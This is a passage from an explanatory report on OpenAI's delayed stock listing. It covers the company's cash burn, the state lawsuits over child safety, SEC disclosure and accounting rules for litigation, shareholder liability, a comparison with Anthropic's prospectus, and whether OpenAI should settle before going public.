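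How close OpenAI is to running out of money depends largely on how much of the $130 billion on its balance sheet is cash. Fortune's source did not break the figure down, and a balance sheet also includes computers, buildings and money owed to the company. The Information reported a forecast that OpenAI would use $40 billion in cash in 2027. At that rate, $130 billion in cash would last about three years, and the funding crisis that some analysts expect by 2027 would look unlikely. OpenAI is considering borrowing to pay for its operations and data centers, so it evidently expects to need more than it has.

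### Whether the lawsuits caused the delay

The lawsuits are not among the reasons reported for the delay between June and December. In June, reports cited volatile markets and Altman's target price, and *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, added the company's unusual structure. In August, Friar linked the date to growth. The December accounts concerned the slow fundraising.

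Altman gave the only detailed explanation on the record, saying in September that it was an ill-advised time to go public "given everything happening with safety". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) explains that Altman was referring to the alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of moving irresponsibly. Garfinkle also wonders whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

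The eight October suits cannot have caused the move to 2027, because Altman had ruled out 2026 a month before the states filed. Florida's suit and the multistate subpoena came early enough to have contributed. Bloomberg reported the delay 13 days after OpenAI received the subpoena, and the phrase "everything happening with safety" could include both. OpenAI would also have good reason not to mention them, since a plaintiff's lawyer could quote such a statement as evidence that the company took the claims seriously. But no public evidence links the lawsuits to the decision, and OpenAI's losses and the market are enough to explain it.

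The Financial Times reported the lower target 16 days after the states filed, so the October suits could have affected the funding round. But investors had other bad news that month. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualized revenue at $50 billion, while many investors had been working with a figure near $70 billion. In Faisal's account, the investors objected to the valuation and OpenAI's need for cash.

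### Which settlements would matter

OpenAI's forecast cash use of $45 billion a year comes to about $123 million a day. The table compares this cash use with four payments based on Meta's cases. The middle two illustrate what the eight states might get at Meta's rates and are not forecasts.

| Payment | Days of OpenAI's cash use | Share of the $20 billion round |
|---|---|---|
| $375 million, the New Mexico jury's penalties | 3 | 2% |
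| $1.3 billion, eight states at the rate of Meta's settlement | 11 | 7% |
| $4.2 billion, eight states at the New Mexico jury's rate | 34 | 21% |
| $18 billion, Meta's settlement with nearly every state | 146 | 90% |

OpenAI could make either of the two smaller payments without changing its plans. The $4.2 billion would be hard to pay all at once but manageable over ten years, when it would add less than 1% to annual cash use. A payment of $18 billion would take nearly everything OpenAI hopes to raise in the current round, and investors may not want to put in money that will go to state governments.

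The lawsuits could cost OpenAI's owners more through a lower share price than through the payments. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1% fall is $12.5 billion, about three times the $4.2 billion. An injunction that slowed the release of new models could easily cause a larger fall, as could internal messages that made a national settlement look likely. Investors therefore need to know what a court might order and what the evidence contains, as well as how much the states are asking for.

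### How a lawsuit enters a prospectus

SEC staff who comment on a confidential draft can ask the company to explain a lawsuit more fully or justify a claim about its products. The company then replies and revises the draft, often several times. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus.

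When a company publishes its registration statement, it must also publish every earlier draft, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. The SEC later publishes its comments and the company's replies. If OpenAI goes ahead with its listing, readers will be able to see how it described Florida's suit in its first draft, whether SEC staff objected, and what it added after the eight states sued.

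Two SEC rules cover most of what a company must disclose about lawsuits in a prospectus. One requires the company to describe any material legal proceeding outside its routine business, including the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must also include proceedings it knows a government is planning.

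A company usually need not tell investors about a suit that mainly seeks damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. If OpenAI's $130 billion were all current assets, the limit would be $13 billion, more than any of the estimates for the eight states. But OpenAI would be unwise to rely on this exception, because the states want penalties and injunctions as well as damages, and the company must add together the amounts at stake in cases that raise largely the same issues.

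OpenAI's duty to disclose the multistate investigation is less clear. In 2016 a federal judge in New York held that the film company Lions Gate did not have to disclose an SEC investigation, because an investigation is not yet a legal proceeding. OpenAI could make the same argument about a subpoena. But it has publicly acknowledged this subpoena, and investors would want to know that up to 42 states might sue.

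The other rule requires a section on risk factors, which explains what makes the company's shares risky to buy. OpenAI could warn that it might lose the lawsuits, that more states might sue, or that a court might restrict ChatGPT. It would have to be careful not to describe something that had already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for continuing to present security failures as hypothetical after discovering one. Alphabet settled the case in 2024 for $350 million. A warning that ChatGPT "could" give a child dangerous advice would have the same defect if OpenAI's records showed that ChatGPT had already done so.

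The prospectus would also clear up some of the confusion about OpenAI's finances. The SEC expects companies that cite measures like annualized revenue to define them, and a company that reports an adjusted loss must present the standard accounting figure at least as prominently.

### Probable and possible losses

American accounting rules sort a pending lawsuit by how likely the company is to lose money on it.

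- If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company records it as an expense immediately, even though it has not yet paid.
- If a loss is reasonably possible, meaning less than likely but more than remote, the company describes the case in the notes to its accounts. It also estimates the loss there or says that it cannot.
- If the chance of a loss is remote, the company usually does not have to mention it.

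When a company expects a loss within a range and no amount in the range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers decided that the company would probably settle with the eight states for between $1.3 billion and $4.2 billion. OpenAI would record $1.3 billion and disclose in the notes that the cost could be up to $2.9 billion higher. The recorded loss would look small beside the quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, and a reader who skipped the notes would miss most of the possible cost.

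At this early stage OpenAI would most likely call a loss reasonably possible and say it cannot estimate the amount. That would be fair, because courts have not yet decided how to count violations. It also suits a defendant, because recording $2 billion for a case would show the other side that the company expects to pay at least that much. Meta's disclosures show how little warning investors may get. In October 2025 Meta told investors that trials over young users, scheduled for 2026, might result in a material loss, and within a year it had agreed to pay up to $18 billion.

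OpenAI may also have to disclose the risk of suits from states that have not yet sued. A company generally has to disclose a potential claim only if someone will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company would lose. With an investigation open and at least ten states already in court, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that further suits are improbable.

### When shareholders rely on safety claims

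Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses from the company if its registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. Executives who sign the statement, directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Altman would have to sign OpenAI's registration statement, which would add to the personal risk he already faces in Florida and Texas.

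Investors' claims can exceed the penalties for the original conduct. For example, a company might raise $60 billion, and its shares might then fall by a quarter after a court releases messages showing that executives knew a safety feature was failing. Buyers who still held their shares could claim up to $15 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proved had another cause, such as a weak market.

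Claims about child safety are particularly exposed to this risk. OpenAI tells parents that it uses age prediction to give minors a safer version of ChatGPT. If it repeated that claim in a prospectus but left out an error rate from its own tests, such as the 12% the Wall Street Journal reported, investors could call the claim a half-truth. They could argue that the missing figure mattered to the share price because it bears on how many lawsuits the company will face.

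Phrasing the claim as an opinion, such as "We believe our protections lead the industry," helps only partly. That sounds like a boast consumer law tolerates, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. An investor could ask whether OpenAI had compared its protections with its rivals' and what it had found.

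After the listing, shareholders can sue over false statements in OpenAI's blog posts, interviews and replies to lawsuits, including reassurances meant for parents, as well as over those in the prospectus. For statements outside the prospectus, they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless. They do not have to show that they saw the statement, because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information.

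State officials can also use these laws, because state pension funds own shares. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of a state pension fund, alleging that the company had misled investors about its products' effects on children. An attorney general could similarly bring one suit against OpenAI on behalf of its users and another on behalf of a state pension fund.

Being frank with investors also carries a legal risk. If OpenAI warned them that its age checks miss many children while telling parents that teenagers are protected by default, the states could show a jury both statements. OpenAI can avoid the contradiction by giving parents the same warnings, as the states say it should have done all along.

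### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is the closest example of how an AI company describes such risks. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published its registration statement on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warns of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and of a governance structure that could make it hard for shareholders to replace directors. The filing also lists the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risks, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

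In its IPO filing, Anthropic defends training its models on copyrighted material as lawful but warns that courts could disagree because the issue is new, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Companies commonly describe pending disputes this way, stating their defense without conceding anything and telling investors that it might fail. OpenAI could do the same with its 29 copyright suits and with the argument that ChatGPT is not legally a product.

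In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the warnings about litigation and regulation together under the heading "Someone Might Sue or Regulate Anthropic". Mowshowitz finds much of the document repetitive boilerplate and argues that Anthropic plays down the danger from AI, mentioning existential risk only briefly. The criticism is useful because a long list of risks can still leave readers unsure which ones the company is worried about.

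Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risk factors. The company raised $81 billion, the most in any IPO, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. The banks also took up an option on 147 million additional shares, according to a related headline in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were 45% above it. The valuation was lower than the $2 trillion first expected, but none of the reports attribute the shortfall to the risk factors.

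OpenAI should not take too much comfort from this. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of almost $17 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss was about 24 times as large. Anthropic also depends mainly on business customers, and its 2025 terms limited its chatbot to adults. Investors who accept a general warning about humanity's future may react differently when eight states accuse a company of deceiving parents about its main product. Those suits specify courts, victims and remedies, and a jury could decide one of them within a few years.

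### What OpenAI has made public

OpenAI has published almost nothing about its filing beyond the short announcement in June. A week earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said only that it had submitted a draft and had not set the number of shares or the price. SEC rules limit what a company can say about a planned offering, so neither notice suggests unusual secrecy.

As of early December, OpenAI had not released its registration statement, audited accounts, risk factors or description of legal proceedings, so nobody outside the company, its advisers and the SEC could tell whether it had recorded a loss for any lawsuit or how it described the states' claims. The draft registration statement it submitted in June could not have covered the October suits, and OpenAI would need to update it before selling shares.

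Anthropic listed 24 days after publishing its registration statement. If OpenAI left the same gap and listed on June 30, 2027, the public would first see its account of the lawsuits in early June.

### Settling first or listing with the cases open

The case for settling before the listing is that OpenAI could tell investors how much it would pay and when, instead of leaving the cost unknown. Its executives would also not have to answer questions about teenagers' deaths while trying to sell shares. A settlement would avoid the risk of a judge granting Florida's request for a temporary injunction while OpenAI was presenting the offering, which would force the company to revise its prospectus and perhaps call off the sale. If OpenAI settled before the states obtained its internal records, those records would be less likely to become public just after new shareholders had bought in.

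One argument for listing before settling is that OpenAI would have more bargaining power afterward, because the states know roughly when it wants to list and a defendant with a deadline tends to pay more. A deal with the eight states would also give other states a figure to use in their own negotiations. No court has yet tested OpenAI's defenses against these states, and an early ruling on how to count violations could greatly reduce what it might owe. Investors regularly buy shares in companies with open lawsuits, provided the companies describe them properly.

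Listing might weaken OpenAI's position in the negotiations. At present it can tell the states that it is losing money and cannot afford a payment like Meta's. An offering as large as Anthropic's would raise more than four times the $18 billion, and the states would see the amount in the prospectus.

OpenAI is unlikely to resolve all the states' lawsuits before the middle of 2027. Meta took almost three years to settle with the states, and eleven states are now suing OpenAI in separate cases, including California over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could more realistically settle with some of them first. An agreement that made its existing protections for teenagers legally binding would give it something concrete to report to investors. But states outside the agreement could keep suing, and OpenAI would still have to warn investors about those lawsuits.
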